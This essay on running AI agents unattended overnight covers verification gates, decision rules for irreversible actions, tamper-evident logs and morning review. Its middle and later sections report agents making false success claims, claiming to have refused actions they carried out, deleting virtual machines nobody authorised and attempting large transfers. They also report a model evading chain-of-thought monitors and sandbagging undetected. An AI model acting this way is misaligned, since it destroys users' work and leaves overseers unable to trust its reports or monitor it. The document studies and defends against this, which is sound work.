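The plan audit also contributed more to the result than the headline suggests, stopping 866 of the 1,050 runs before the agent had done anything. Of the 184 runs that started, 10 (5.4%) ended in a false success. On the real problems, at most 67 of the 750 runs can have started. Deng argues that the comparison with StateFlow isolates the effect of requiring a gate to pass, because the two systems are otherwise alike. But StateFlow also lacked a plan audit, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the gates from the effect of refusing to start.

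The count of false successes may be too low. Deng lists three runs as stalls, although their stored status was "done" and they failed the hidden tests. Counting them as false successes would raise the rate to 1.2%. All ten false successes that Deng counts came from the strongest of the three models. Deng's explanation is that the weaker models couldn't write code plausible enough to pass. Most runs stopped before the model wrote any code, so the weaker models may also have had fewer plans accepted.

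The gates made no measurable difference on easy tasks. In an earlier trial, two frontier models solved all seven tasks and made no false claims, both with Goal-Autopilot and with a plain loop. In the large experiment, the false success rates on the 20 small exercises were 1.7% for Goal-Autopilot, 2.7% for Reflexion and 3.3% for StateFlow, and the difference between Goal-Autopilot and StateFlow could easily be due to chance. An operator with a strong model and simple tasks may therefore gain nothing from the gates, although it is hard to know beforehand which tasks are simple.

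Goal-Autopilot also failed to report some correct work as done. In a first trial with four tasks, it wrote two correct programs but ran out of its 15 minutes before the last gate could run, so neither counted as done. In another trial with five models and 35 runs, it reported 10 correct programs but left 7 other correct ones unreported. The audit blocked 14 of the 35 runs, including 7 by the four stronger models. In most of those 7 blocked runs, the goal listed many kinds of input to reject, and the plan didn't mention all of them.

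The harness should save the files from every stopped task, along with a list of the gates still outstanding, so that unclaimed work is easy to recover. If a program is finished but one gate hasn't run, for example, a person can run that gate.

The experiment nearly produced a false result. In the first version, both baselines appeared to make false claims in every run. A change to the test software had added an option that the agent program rejected, so no model ran. The scripts ignored the error and exited normally, and the harness recorded "done". Deng noticed only because a rate of 100% looked too neat, and admits that a bug producing a believable 30% would have gone into the paper. The corrected numbers come from a complete rerun of the baselines.

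### Keeping unverified results out of later tasks

A task that ends without passing its gate may still leave a file that looks finished, and the queue needs to prevent later tasks from building on it. The harness can do this by moving unverified results to a folder the agent can't read, and by starting a task only when every task it depends on has passed its gate. Telling the agent to ignore the files would be less reliable.

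The rule applies only to what the gate tested. In task B, the gate confirms that the list of matches is complete and that the €180 is on the list of differences. A later task that prepares the monthly report can use the list of differences but not a "corrected" ledger total, because no gate has established which figure is right.

The agent completes less work with this safeguard, and how much less depends mostly on how the tasks are connected. The table assumes that each task the agent starts has the same chance of passing its gate, and that a task blocked by an earlier one doesn't run.

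| How the 40 tasks depend on each other | Done if 90% pass | Done if 70% pass |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 36 | 28 |
| Eight chains of five | 29 | 16 |
| One chain of 40 | 9 | 2 |

In a single chain, an overly strict gate on task 3 can stop the agent for the rest of the night, even if its work was correct. So the operator should break long chains wherever a task can start from the original files, so that if one chain stops, the agent can continue with another. Tasks that many others depend on should come early and have the most reliable gates.

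A milder rule would let the agent continue from an unverified result on a separate copy of the files. The harness would mark everything the agent produced there as provisional and discard it if the first result turned out to be wrong. This uses time when the machine would otherwise be idle, and most of the work may be usable. But somebody has to review the first result before any of the later work can be used, and the agent may spend five hours on files that the reviewer throws away. Provisional work makes the most sense late in the night, when no tasks with verified inputs remain.

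Neither rule stops a wrong result that has passed its gate, so the harness should also record the hashes of the files each task used. If a person rejects the result of task 5 in the morning, a short program can find every task that used it, directly or through another task, and put them back in the queue.

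## What should the agent do when it can neither check nor ask?

In task D, the agent has permission to delete the old backups and a note that the owner agreed, but it can't confirm the note before morning. It has more choices than deleting them or giving up:

- Delete the backups now.
- Do something similar that a person can undo, such as moving them to a spare disk.
- Prepare the deletion, with an exact list of files, and leave it in the outbox for the owner to approve.
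- Move to another task and come back if new information turns up, such as an email from the owner.
- Make a recorded stop, which means leaving the task unfinished and writing down why.

An agent can combine several of these. It might put the deletion in the outbox, record why it stopped and start on task E.

### When waiting is cheaper

Let p be the chance that the action is right, L the loss if it is wrong, and W the cost of waiting until morning. Acting now has an expected loss of (1 − p)L. Waiting costs W, assuming that the morning review catches the error if there is one. The agent should therefore act now only if

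$$(1-p)\,L < W$$

Suppose there is a 97% chance that the owner agreed to delete the backups, a wrong deletion would cost €20,000, and keeping them for another night costs €50. The expected loss from deleting them is 0.03 × €20,000 = €600, which is more than €50, so the agent should wait. It should delete them only if it is more than 99.75% sure that the owner agreed. If a wrong deletion cost only €20, the expected loss would be €0.60, and the agent should delete them.

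The agent can often reduce L by choosing a different action. If it moves the backups to a spare disk, a mistake may cost only €20, the price of having somebody move them back. Moving them to another folder on the same disk would be just as easy to undo, but it wouldn't free any space. L also has to include side effects, such as a restore program failing because the files have moved.

The rule favors acting too much when p is low, because a delay costs nothing if the action would have been wrong. A more exact version compares (1 − p)L with pW. At 97% the difference is small, since the cost of waiting only falls from €50 to €48.50. But with L at €20, the simple rule would have the agent act even if it knew that the owner had refused, while the exact version would have it act only if p is above 29%.

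The assumption about the morning review matters more. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, studies a small model that can hand its work to a stronger one, which is right with probability q. If a person takes the place of the stronger model, the agent should act when

$$(1-p)\,L < W + (1-q)\,L$$

When q = 1, this reduces to the simple rule. The owner of the backups knows whether she agreed, so her q is close to 1. A busy colleague who approves everything in the outbox is right exactly as often as the agent, so q = p and the company pays €50 for a delay that prevents no mistakes. In task D, waiting is worthwhile only if the reviewer is right more than 97.25% of the time.

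### Why the agent shouldn't supply the numbers

If p is the agent's own estimate, it should be lowered, because models usually overestimate their chances of success. An agent that reports 99.9% when the true figure is 97% will calculate an expected loss of €20 and delete the backups, although the real expected loss is €600. Shaikh proves that the extra loss from such decisions depends on how well calibrated the estimate is, and argues that improving calibration helps more than using a cleverer decision rule. If the agent states 97% and we use records of past runs to correct that to 85%, the expected loss rises from €600 to €3,000.

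In the most serious cases, the agent has to be right so often that past records can't show whether it is reliable enough to act. To show with 95% confidence that it is right more than 99.75% of the time, an operator would need about 1,200 similar deletions in a row without a mistake, and hardly any company has that many.

A fixed rule is safer for irreversible actions. For example, the operator can forbid the agent to delete backups unattended, however confident it is. The rule will usually delay a deletion that would have been fine. But over 100 such nights, waiting would cost €5,000, while deleting the backups every time would cost €60,000 on average, if the agent is really right 97% of the time.

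Models also don't seem to become more careful when an action would change something. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. In one task of each pair, the agent should go ahead. The other task has a single change, such as a missing detail or conflicting records, that means the agent should refuse or ask. On average, the models did the right thing in 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and 59.1% of those they shouldn't have. In the tasks they shouldn't have carried out, they refused 63% of the time when the work would change something and 62% when it only required a report.

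In one of these tests, three models tried to send a bank transfer of $5 million. The transfers failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money. A payment limit that the agent can't change would block such transfers even when the account holds enough.

### Deletions that nobody asked for

The best-documented recent case of this behaviour is GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each continued recorded coding sessions by OpenAI staff from the same points. A monitoring model then rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5 did. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low, but it saw a similar increase when it monitored real use inside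 the company.

In one real case, a user authorised Sol to delete remote virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It killed running processes and forcibly removed working copies of code. Later it acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost. It stopped when the user objected, but if it had been running unattended at 02:00, nobody would have been there to object.

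OpenAI attributes such behaviour to overeagerness and to a permissive reading of instructions, where the model assumes it may do anything not clearly prohibited. A list of forbidden actions is therefore a poor safeguard, since the operator won't think of everything. It is better to list what the agent may do and have the harness or the operating system block the rest. Instructions that emphasise persistence can also make the behaviour stronger, so it is risky to tell an overnight agent "don't stop until everything is finished".

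A separate test measured whether models avoid overwriting a user's changes. OpenAI reports scores of 0.83 for Sol, 0.88 for GPT-5.5, and 0.81 and 0.73 for the smaller Terra and Luna models. When the model also had to complete the task correctly, Sol and GPT-5.5 both scored 0.44. Part of the difference in the first set of scores may be due to extra cautionary instructions, which OpenAI used when testing and releasing earlier models but stopped relying on for GPT-5.6.

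Sol did better when it had an explicit policy on when to ask for confirmation. While operating a computer, it scored 0.98 for financial transactions and 0.99 for high-stakes messages. These scores aren't comparable with the AgentAbstain results, but they suggest a written rule helps. Even so, an operator shouldn't rely on the model alone to block payments when it may miss one in fifty.

Outside OpenAI, the evidence is anecdotal. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes a user whose agent cleared database tables by running destructive tests. The investor Matt Shumer reported that his agent had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. He had given it full access to the computer, and a sandbox would probably have limited the damage.

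### GenericAgent's overnight policy

GenericAgent, an open-source agent that its developers described in April 2026, has worked overnight under limits of this kind. A script starts it when the user has been away for more than 30 minutes, and it then chooses its own tasks. In the session the developers describe, the policy allowed it to inspect the computer, write reports, create tools and do reversible local maintenance. The policy excluded publishing, payments and destructive changes to the system.

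During the session, the agent found a stock-trading program that was using 939 network ports and 509 MB of memory at 03:00. Finding it only required inspection, but closing it to free the ports might have interrupted a trade. The agent also wrote a script to monitor ports, found two known flaws in an installed software package and corrected inconsistent filenames in its own history. It visited websites too, which an offline agent couldn't do, but the rest of the policy works without a connection.

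Fewer changes are reversible offline. Uninstalling a package is easy to undo on a connected computer, but an isolated one can't download the package again. The operator should allow a change only if everything needed to undo it is already on the machine.

The session is weak evidence that the policy is safe. The developers chose it as a showcase from more than 500 sessions, and they don't explain how they enforced the limits or how often the agent broke them. In their usual procedure for failures, the agent tries a small correction, then a different approach, and then asks a human for help. When nobody is awake to help, the agent has to stop and record that it stopped.

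### The cost of stopping at every doubt

GenericAgent's developers warn that an agent with very few permissions will be safe but useless. An agent that has enough permissions but stops at every doubt is not much more useful. Suppose it is unsure about 20 of the 40 tasks, and in each case it could take a reversible action with a 90% chance of being right. If each mistake costs €20 and each delay €50, stopping on all 20 costs €1,000, while acting costs €40 on average. OpenAI treats unnecessary requests for confirmation as a fault, because an agent can use them to avoid a task that is already clear.

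A good test has to penalise needless refusals as well as actions the agent should have held back from. AgentAbstain pairs a task the model should carry out with a version where it should hold back. The model gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so one that always refuses scores zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. Claude Opus 4.7 scored less than a point lower and was the only model that did better when it should have held back than when it should have acted. Being good at the tasks didn't make a model better at recognising when to stop.

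The models were best at noticing that they lacked a necessary tool, getting 67% of those pairs right, and worst at handling conflicting evidence, getting 28% right. An offline agent may therefore be more likely to notice the missing test runner in task A than to notice that the disagreement in task B should stop it from correcting the ledger. When the warning sign appeared during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had seen it in a tool's output.

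Liu and colleagues also found that in 17.8% of the runs in which the agent should have refused or asked, it took no harmful action but never explained why it had stopped. A silent stop is safe, but in the morning it looks the same as a crash. In another 2.6%, the agent carried out the action or delivered the result and then claimed to have refused. The harness should check the files before it accepts a recorded stop, as it does for a "done".

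Asking useful questions is difficult too. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removed or obscured several necessary facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks, and gave four models a tool for asking a simulated person about them. The models solved 75 to 89% of the tasks within three attempts when they had all the information, but only 4 to 24% when they had to work out what to ask. On the programming tasks, every model asked about fewer than half of the missing facts. The benchmark also penalises irrelevant questions, so an agent that uncovers four of five missing facts by asking 50 questions scores only 14.5%.

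An operator can collect the agent's questions at 21:00, while somebody is still there to answer them, but the agent needs to explore the files first. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the missing facts when it could explore and run queries, but 11% when it saw only the task description.

The tasks were missing an average of 3.8 facts, which typically came up one after another. If an overnight agent stops at the first, the operator may answer one question each morning for four days. The agent should instead make a provisional assumption, continue on a separate copy of the files and record every other question that comes up. Trinh and colleagues also trained a model with 32 billion parameters to ask better questions. It then solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over between programming and databases, so training may fix part of this weakness.

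### Safe mode on spacecraft

Spacecraft have long had a standard way to wait for help, called safe mode. When a spacecraft detects a fault it can't handle, it switches off equipment it doesn't need, turns its solar panels towards the Sun, keeps its radio ready and waits for instructions from Earth. The aim is to make sure people can still recover the spacecraft, even if it does no science for days.

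When the agent stops a task because it can neither check nor ask, it should record the stop, save what it has finished, undo any half-made change and put its question where somebody will see it. It can then continue with unrelated tasks. For example, an agent that is unsure about one set of backups can still work on customer complaints.

The agent may have hung, as on Deep Space 1, and then it can't start this procedure. The harness therefore has to restore the last good version of the files itself when the lease runs out.

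Waiting can also be the more dangerous choice. If a spacecraft shuts down its engine during the burn that puts it into orbit, it may fly past the planet, so engineers often design it to continue through faults that would normally trigger safe mode. A company has the same problem if the disk will fill up at 03:00 and stop the ordering system, which would cost €5,000. Deleting the backups, with an expected loss of €600, would now be cheaper than waiting. Before leaving, the operator should approve one limited response to this, such as moving four named files to a spare disk when less than 5% of the space is free.

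## What should be logged, and can the log be trusted?

In the morning, the operator wants to know whether the tests for task C passed. The harness may have recorded that it ran the test command at 02:52 and received exit code 0, and the agent may have written "All tests pass." The harness's entry is evidence because it records something that happened on the machine, but the agent could have written its account without running any tests.

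### Evidence and the agent's account

The harness should record the evidence because it carries out the agent's tool calls. It starts each command, receives the exit code and output, and can hash files before and after. The model only reads and writes about this information, so its account can omit a failed run or describe one that never happened. In Advani's airline runs, agents claimed success in 45% of their failures, and a log made up of their closing messages would contain all of those false claims.

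When an agent judges its own results, its log can look like steady progress for weeks. Park and Choi describe an agent that worked on a consumer web service for 61 cycles over about six weeks. It accepted all 57 cycles that it evaluated, while arrivals, signups, payments and search listings stayed flat or at zero. This is one anonymous case, and Park and Choi use it only to motivate their experiment.

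The harness should also store raw results, as Deng's Goal-Autopilot does when it runs a gate. The word "passed" is an interpretation, and the script that writes it may be wrong. Deng's test scripts once recorded runs as done even though no model had run. Someone with the command, the exit code and the full output can find a mistake like that.

The log has to record what actually ran. The overnight agent whose linter kept changing the learning rate could have truthfully logged the value it set, even though the run used a different one. The harness should therefore hash each file just before running it.

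The agent's account still belongs in the log, because nothing else on the machine records what the agent assumed or why it chose one option over another. It should go in separate fields labeled as coming from the agent.

### A sample entry for task C

Suppose the agent has upgraded the library to version 4.2.1 on a separate branch. The first test run failed because the new version had renamed a function, so the agent changed two lines of the project's code and tried again. The harness then adds this entry, in which the hashes are invented and shortened:

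| Field | Entry | Written by | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | C, attempt 2: "Upgrade the library because of the security flaw" | Harness | Gives the exact instruction and shows that there was an earlier attempt |
| Versions | Model file 7be1…, harness 1.8, test runner 8.2 | Harness | Identifies the software behind the result |
| Clock | 10 December, 02:52; 4 h 52 min since the start | Harness | Dates the entry and helps to expose a wrong clock |
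| Inputs | Package 4.2.1 (c40d…), code at commit 51ae…, flaw database of 1 December (08f2…) | Harness | Identifies the exact files the agent used |
| Action | Edit of two lines in `export.py`, saved as commit e93b… | Harness | Lets a person inspect or undo the change |
| Check and result | The test command; exit code 0; 212 tests passed, 0 failed, 3 skipped; full output in file 6d17… | Harness | Shows that the gate ran and what came back |
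| Assumptions | "The requester wants the smallest upgrade that removes the flaw" | Agent | Gives the requester something to confirm or correct |
| Unchecked | "Flaws published after 1 December" | Agent and harness | Tells a person with a connection what to look up |
| Status | Gate passed; check a current flaw database before use | Harness | Keeps the condition attached to the result |

The hash of a local model file identifies the model exactly. With a hosted model, the harness can record only the name and version that the provider returns. The clock field records the elapsed time as well as the date, in case the date is wrong.

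The log entry for a test run includes the number of skipped tests because exit code 0 doesn't show whether any were skipped. If three tests were skipped and they are the ones that use the library, the pass is very little evidence that the code works with it.

An agent can't list a gap it hasn't noticed, so an empty "unchecked" field doesn't mean it checked everything. The harness should add what it can determine automatically, such as which gates didn't run and how old the flaw database is.

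Full outputs may contain passwords or, in task E, customers' names, so the operator should restrict who can read them. Keeping the log apart from the agent's working files also makes the log easier to use. When Anthropic ran its hosted agents with everything in one container, its engineers had to open a shell inside the container to investigate a fault. The container often held user data, so they effectively could not debug it.

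### Append-only storage

Suppose the harness kept only a status field for task C. The field would change from "running" to "failed" at 02:31, back to "running", and then to "done" at 02:52. At 06:00 the operator would see only "done" and couldn't tell that the tests had failed once or what changed before they passed. That history matters because a pass after a failed attempt deserves a closer look.

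In an append-only log, the harness adds entries and never changes or removes them. It corrects a mistake by adding a new entry that refers to the old one. A short program can work out each task's current status from its latest entry. The harness can then safely overwrite the task queue, because the program can rebuild it from the log.

Park and Choi recommend the same rule, arguing that an agent that can overwrite a field can change the record of its past to fit its current account. They call this a design note that their experiment didn't test, but it hardly needs a test, since an overwritten value is lost unless somebody kept a copy. Goal-Autopilot keeps such copies in git, so a person can review them in order.

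The harness should log each command once before it starts and again when it ends. The command interrupted by the power failure at 00:19 in task B would then have a start entry but no end entry. If the harness logged only finished commands, that command would not appear in the log at all.

In Anthropic's hosted service, the session log is stored outside the model's context window, the sandbox and the harness. The harness sends each event to the log, so messages removed when it compacts the conversation are still there. The harness can shorten or rearrange events before passing them to the model without changing the stored versions. It can also fetch the few events that led up to a particular moment, which helps explain, for example, why an agent deleted a file.

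On an isolated machine, the log can be stored in a folder owned by a different user account. The agent's tools then can't write to it unless the agent gains that account's rights.

### A hash chain over three entries

File permissions offer no protection against an intruder who controls the whole machine, for example through a malicious package. A hash chain can expose some later changes to the log. The harness stores each entry eᵢ with a hash hᵢ, which covers the entry and the previous hash:

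$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means that the harness joins the two pieces of data.

Real hash functions take too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy one that multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the entry and keeps the last four digits. Each entry is a time and an exit code written as one number, so 2311 means 02:31 with exit code 1. The starting hash is 5000.

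| Entry | What it records | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2140 | 02:14, install command, exit code 0 | 7 × 5000 + 2140 = 37140 | 7140 |
| 2311 | 02:31, tests, exit code 1 | 7 × 7140 + 2311 = 52291 | 2291 |
| 2520 | 02:52, tests, exit code 0 | 7 × 2291 + 2520 = 18557 | 8557 |

Suppose somebody changes 2311 to 2310 to hide the failed test. Anyone who recalculates the second hash gets 2290, which doesn't match the stored 2291. If the forger replaces that hash too, the third one should be 8550, but the log still has 8557. Deleting the second entry or swapping it with the third also breaks the chain. To hide a change, the forger has to recalculate every hash from that point on.

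The toy rule is not secure, because after changing the second entry to 2310, the forger could change the third to 2527 and get the original final hash of 8557 again. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with a function such as SHA-256. Git has the same structure, since each commit's identifier depends on the identifier of the commit before it.

A hash chain can't detect an entry that was false when it was written. If the harness records exit code 0 for a test that never ran, the hashes will still match. Wu's 22 incidents came from ordinary faults, and a hash chain would probably have exposed none of them. For most operators, logging the right things therefore matters more than protecting the log with cryptography.

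Checking the chain also can't detect entries missing from the end. If somebody deletes the third entry, the hashes 7140 and 2291 still form a valid chain. Because the hash function is public, whoever controls the machine can also rewrite the whole log. For example, a rewritten log with the entries 2140, 2310 and 2520 and the hashes 7140, 2290 and 8550 passes every check.

### Keys that change after every entry

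Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, protect the entries that a machine wrote before an intruder took it over. The machine starts with a secret key A₀, which a second, trusted machine also has. For entry j, it does the following:

1. It calculates the chain hash Yⱼ from the encrypted entry, the entry's type and the previous chain hash.
2. It uses the current key Aⱼ to calculate a message authentication code, a short value that nobody can produce without the key: $Z_j = \mathrm{MAC}_{A_j}(Y_j)$.
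3. It calculates the next key, $A_{j+1} = H(A_j)$, and permanently deletes Aⱼ.

An intruder who takes over at 02:40 finds only the latest key. The intruder can't feasibly run the hash function backwards to get the earlier keys, and so can't produce a valid code for an altered 02:31 entry. The trusted machine can calculate all the keys from A₀ and check every entry. The intruder can still add false entries after 02:40, and Schneier and Kelsey point out that these might describe a fake attack hours after the real one. Reviewers therefore can't use the log to establish when the intrusion began.

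To let reviewers detect a missing end, the machine finishes the log by writing a closing record and deleting the last key. If the closing record is missing, someone may have cut the log short, or the machine may have lost power before writing it.

The method suits offline work fairly well. A courier can carry the start-up messages on diskettes, or the machine's owner can read about 22 digits over the telephone. Today, the operator could put A₀ on a USB stick before going home. The method assumes the current key is in short-term memory, so a power failure would destroy it. The harness would then have to start a new log with a new key.

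Anyone with A₀ can also forge the entire log. That includes the operator, so the codes alone won't convince a customer who doubts the operator's word. Kelsey considers a later version by Jason Holt, which uses digital signatures, far more practical, according to an email quoted in Travis H.'s *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006). A reader can check a signature without being able to create one. Kelsey adds that such logs work only if the machine is trustworthy when it writes them.

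### Tree-structured logs

Checking a chain means going through all of it, which is quick for one night's entries but slow for a log that a large company has kept for years. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, therefore arrange the hashes as a tree. A log with eight entries has eight hashes in the bottom row. The next row has four hashes, each covering two from the row below, and so on up to a single root hash that covers the whole log.

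To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the log's keeper supplies the entry, the hash of entry 4, the joint hash of entries 1 and 2, and the joint hash of entries 5 to 8. An auditor can calculate the root from these and compare it with the published one. For a log with 80 million entries, the tree needs about 27 levels. Crosby and Wallach report that the proof for one randomly chosen entry takes 3 KB, compared with 800 MB for a chain. The keeper can also prove that two roots published at different times agree about all the entries covered by the earlier one, which exposes a keeper who rewrites part of the log.

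The tree exposes altered entries only if auditors collect the roots and ask for proofs. If the keeper knows that nobody will audit an entry, it can alter that entry without being caught. The tree also doesn't detect entries that were false when they were logged. A chain is enough for 40 tasks on one machine, but a company with many agents could use a tree to prove a single entry to a customer without handing over the rest of the log.

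### Copying the latest hash elsewhere

The simplest remedy is to copy the latest hash somewhere the agent can't write. If 8557 is written on paper, neither the rewritten log ending in 8550 nor the shortened one ending in 2291 will match it.

When the model is hosted and only the sandbox is offline, the harness has a connection and can send the hash to another server. An isolated machine needs something local, such as a printer, a write-once disc or a second computer that only accepts new lines. If the harness prints the hash every ten minutes, the run from 22:00 to 06:00 produces 48 short lines. An intruder can then rewrite only the entries added since the last printout. Schneier and Kelsey suggest basing the interval on how often one expects a takeover. Two machines can also store each other's latest hashes, so a forger would have to alter both logs.

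A copied hash can prove that log entries are missing, but it can't restore them. Schneier and Kelsey note that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion, and that doing so requires keeping the entries themselves on write-once storage or paper.

| Problem | Chain alone | Chain with changing keys | Chain with copied hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody edits an entry but not the hashes | Detected | Detected | Detected |
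| An intruder rewrites the log and its hashes | Missed | Detected for entries from before the takeover | Detected for entries up to the last copy |
| Somebody deletes the end | Missed | Detected if a closing record is due, though a crash looks the same | Detected up to the last copy |
| The entry was false from the start | Missed | Missed | Missed |

For one agent on one machine, a log that the agent can't write to and a hash of that log regularly copied off the machine are probably enough. Keys that change over time are most useful when the machine has nowhere to send a copy during the night.

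### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. The harness can log this text if it receives it. The chain of thought can explain things that the rest of the log doesn't. In Roig's tests, for example, DeepSeek's chain of thought often revealed a substitution that the answer file didn't.

But the reasoning may omit or misstate what led to the action. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, recognised far more evaluations when asked afterwards than it mentioned without prompting. The question may have prompted some of those answers, so the difference doesn't exactly measure what the model left out. Training can also make the reasoning less reliable. Park and Choi cite 2025 work by Baker and colleagues that found training can lead an agent to get around a monitor that reads its reasoning.

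The most recent evidence, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026), reports that GPT-6 Astra has lower monitorability than GPT-5.6 Sol, which roughly means that misbehaviour is harder to detect by reading its reasoning. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded detection during sabotage tasks.

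The drop in monitorability seems large. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's system card as describing a "substantial decrease" from previous models. Forkast (2026), a trade news site, reports that the score for control over the reasoning rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra.

OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary text, which suggests that evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's coding tasks, Astra was flagged for more serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. If the flags depended partly on the written reasoning, some of this improvement could be because Astra is harder to monitor.

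In a 2025 paper, OpenAI researchers and others called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" means of monitoring agents, according to Gizmodo. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass the model's internal data through the same layers repeatedly. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people can't read a model's reasoning steps at all.

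The operator should therefore store the reasoning as part of the agent's account of its work. A reviewer should look first at tasks where the reasoning mentions that a test didn't run, but shouldn't skip a task because its reasoning has no such remark. OpenAI also concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought. Its results don't show how faithful a small local model's reasoning is, so an operator who runs one can't assume its reasoning is any more faithful.

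### What the EU AI Act requires

Some operators will also have a legal duty to keep logs. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, monitor it once it is on the market, and monitor its operation.

The duty covers only high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, these include stand-alone systems for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that ranks job applicants overnight would probably be high-risk, but one that reconciles invoices or fixes a test probably wouldn't.

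The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed it. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duty will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into products already covered by EU product safety law.

Article 12 sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, which input data produced a match and who verified the result. The appliedAI Institute notes that the Act doesn't specify which data other systems must record, so the choice depends on the system's purpose and a risk assessment. Article 12 doesn't mention hash chains or any other protection against tampering. Under Article 19, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu,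 providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

The sample entry for task C already contains more than most of these rules require, but it may still omit something important. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, versions and errors aren't enough when people work with a high-risk system, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. The paper's reading of the law doesn't bind regulators, but the point applies to task D whatever the law requires. If the owner approves the deletion in the morning, the log should record who approved it, when, and which list of files she saw.

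## How should people review the work afterwards?

OpenAI tells Codex users to always review the agent's outputs and its work log. For one task that may take ten minutes, but for a queue of 40 it could take most of a working day. The reviewer therefore needs a fixed order of work and a rule for what to leave unread. A sensible order for the morning is:

1. Confirm that the log is complete.
2. Rerun the gates on a clean machine.
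3. Make the checks that needed a connection.
4. Read the recorded stops and the agent's assumptions.
5. Inspect every action that is irreversible or could cause a large loss.
6. Check a random sample of the rest.
7. Release the outbox.

Programs can do most of the first three steps, and those steps often make later reading unnecessary. For example, nobody needs to study a patch that fails its tests on another computer. The outbox comes last because nobody can recall a sent email.

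### The log and the clean machine

To confirm that the log is complete, the operator compares its hashes with the last copy stored elsewhere, looks for the closing record and checks that all 40 tasks have a final status. If entries are missing, the operator should treat every task from that period as unverified, regardless of its status in the queue.

Work that passed the gates on the agent's machine may still depend on something on that machine that nobody has listed. Vangala and Malik (2026) studied this problem in *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, using 1,000 small projects by three coding agents. Each agent had to list the software packages its program needed. Vangala and Malik ran each project in a fresh environment and traced which packages it loaded. The lists often left out needed packages or included unneeded ones, and functional tests didn't reveal these errors. Agreement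 between agents on the same task was as low as 7%.

Reviewers should run the program and its tests on a clean machine. An offline agent can easily use a package left over from an earlier project, so its tests pass but the program fails on a colleague's laptop. A clean machine exposes the missing package, as well as any reliance on settings or temporary files that the agent changed while working. Reviewers should install the exact versions recorded in the log, since a newer version could cause a different failure. The machine should have no passwords or access to live systems, because it will run code that nobody has read yet.

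### Checks that needed a connection

Reviewers can now look up the facts that the agent's conditional claims for tasks C, D and E depend on. A program can search the current flaw database and the latest bank file, and a person can ask the owner about the four backup files through a channel the agent can't write to.

Other people may also have changed the shared files during the night. *Disconnected Operation in the Coda File System* (Kistler and Satyanarayanan, 1992) describes a system built for this situation. Coda stored shared files on servers at Carnegie Mellon University, and a laptop kept copies of the files its user was likely to need. When the laptop lost its connection, the user worked on the copies and the laptop logged every change. After reconnecting, the laptop sent the log to the servers, which replayed the changes on the shared files.

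Every file had an identifier that changed with each update, and the log recorded the identifier of the version the laptop had started from. If the server's file still had that identifier, nobody else had changed it, and the server accepted the new version. If the identifiers differed, the server cancelled the whole replay for that group of files. The laptop saved the log, and the user could compare it with the server's files and replay all or part of it by hand.

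The file hashes in an overnight agent's log can be used to detect conflicts, as Coda's identifiers were. But one conflict shouldn't hold up all 40 tasks. Kistler and Satyanarayanan were modifying Coda to replay each group of dependent changes separately, and a queue can do the same with each chain of dependent tasks.

Coda checked only for two changes to the same file. The University of Washington's notes on *Disconnected Operation in the Coda File System* describe a case it would miss, in which a user reads an outdated file and uses it to write a different one. The second file is "tainted", and so is anything based on it. In task B, a bookkeeper in another office might correct the ledger at 01:00, after the agent had copied it. Coda would have accepted the agent's list of differences because nobody else had changed that file, even though the list describes an old ledger. The morning check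 should therefore compare the hashes of all the files the agent read, including those it didn't change.

Conflicts were rare among Coda's intended users. Kistler and Satyanarayanan recorded a year of changes on servers used by more than 400 computer scientists. The chance that two different people changed the same file or folder less than a day apart was at most 0.75%. Satyanarayanan, Kistler and colleagues still considered the approach viable after about two years of use (*Experience with Disconnected Operation in a Mobile Computing Environment*, 1993).

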